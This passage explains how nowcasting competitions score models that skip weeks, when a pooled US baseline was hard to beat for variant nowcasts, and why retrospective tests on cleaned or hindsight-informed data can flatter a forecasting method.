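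Teams sometimes skip a week, which makes plain averages misleading. When lower scores are better, a team that scores 2 in an easy week and 10 in a hard one averages 6. A team that entered only the easy week and scored 3 would seem better, although it did worse in the week they share. The organisers therefore compare each pair of models on the nowcasts both submitted and average the ratios of their scores. This average is a convenient summary but not a proper score, so they also report the underlying scores.

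Between October 2024 and June 2025, a baseline that combined all American sequences and gave every state the same estimate was hard to beat. Outside California, the best other model performed about as well, with a relative energy score of 0.99. Two models built only for California improved on the baseline by 1 to 2 per cent, probably because they used more complete and faster data from the state's own laboratories.

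Borrowing national data worked here and failed for the German children because the amounts of data were so different. Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each had one sequence in the whole period, while California had 9,220. One sequence is too few to estimate a state's variant mix, even if that mix differs from the national one. Local detail sometimes helped where there were more data, as in Colorado, where the best model's relative energy score was 0.79. The baseline has since done less well, so its advantage may not last.

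### Why tests on old data can flatter a method

A retrospective test, such as an insurer's back-test, takes less work than a daily competition and is sometimes the only option. But it is hard to exclude all the information an analyst did not have at the time.

The test data may be cleaner than the data analysts had at the time. In the example of the 20 duplicate reports for day 3, a test that uses the corrected file starts from 20 reports, but an analyst working on that day had 40 and would have given a nowcast twice as high. Johnson and colleagues had to use a final, cleaned version of the German triangle because nobody had systematically kept the daily versions, so their tests could not reproduce the problems that withdrawn records caused the Hub's teams.

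The method may also reflect knowledge that nobody had at the time. When the Hub's teams reran their models, they already knew that long delays mattered and that their intervals had been too narrow, so doubling KIT's maximum delay was an obvious improvement. Höhle and an der Heiden caution that details are easy to model in hindsight, and say that their results would differ for another stretch of the outbreak. Early June had many cases and erratic reporting, while later weeks had few cases and steadier delays.

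Careful researchers tune their models on one period and test them on another. Mellor and colleagues tuned theirs on four weeks in October 2023, to avoid scoring them on the same data. But all the weekly coverage figures they report are multiples of 1/23, and there are 23 Sundays from 8 October to 10 March, so their averages seem to include the four tuning weeks. Cases were still rising towards their winter level in those weeks, so the effect on the scores is probably small.

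Working conditions are also easier in a retrospective study, where a slow model can run overnight and a researcher can repeat a failed run. In the Hub, nearly every model was missing on some days because of technical problems. The organisers overlooked a step that would have kept the ensemble's quantiles in the right order, though this affected few nowcasts.

The Hub's organisers hoped to measure the effect of hindsight directly. They asked the teams to apply their models to data from July to November 2021 before the real-time test began, so they could compare each model's results on old and new data. Only two teams finished in time, and the organisers dropped the comparison.
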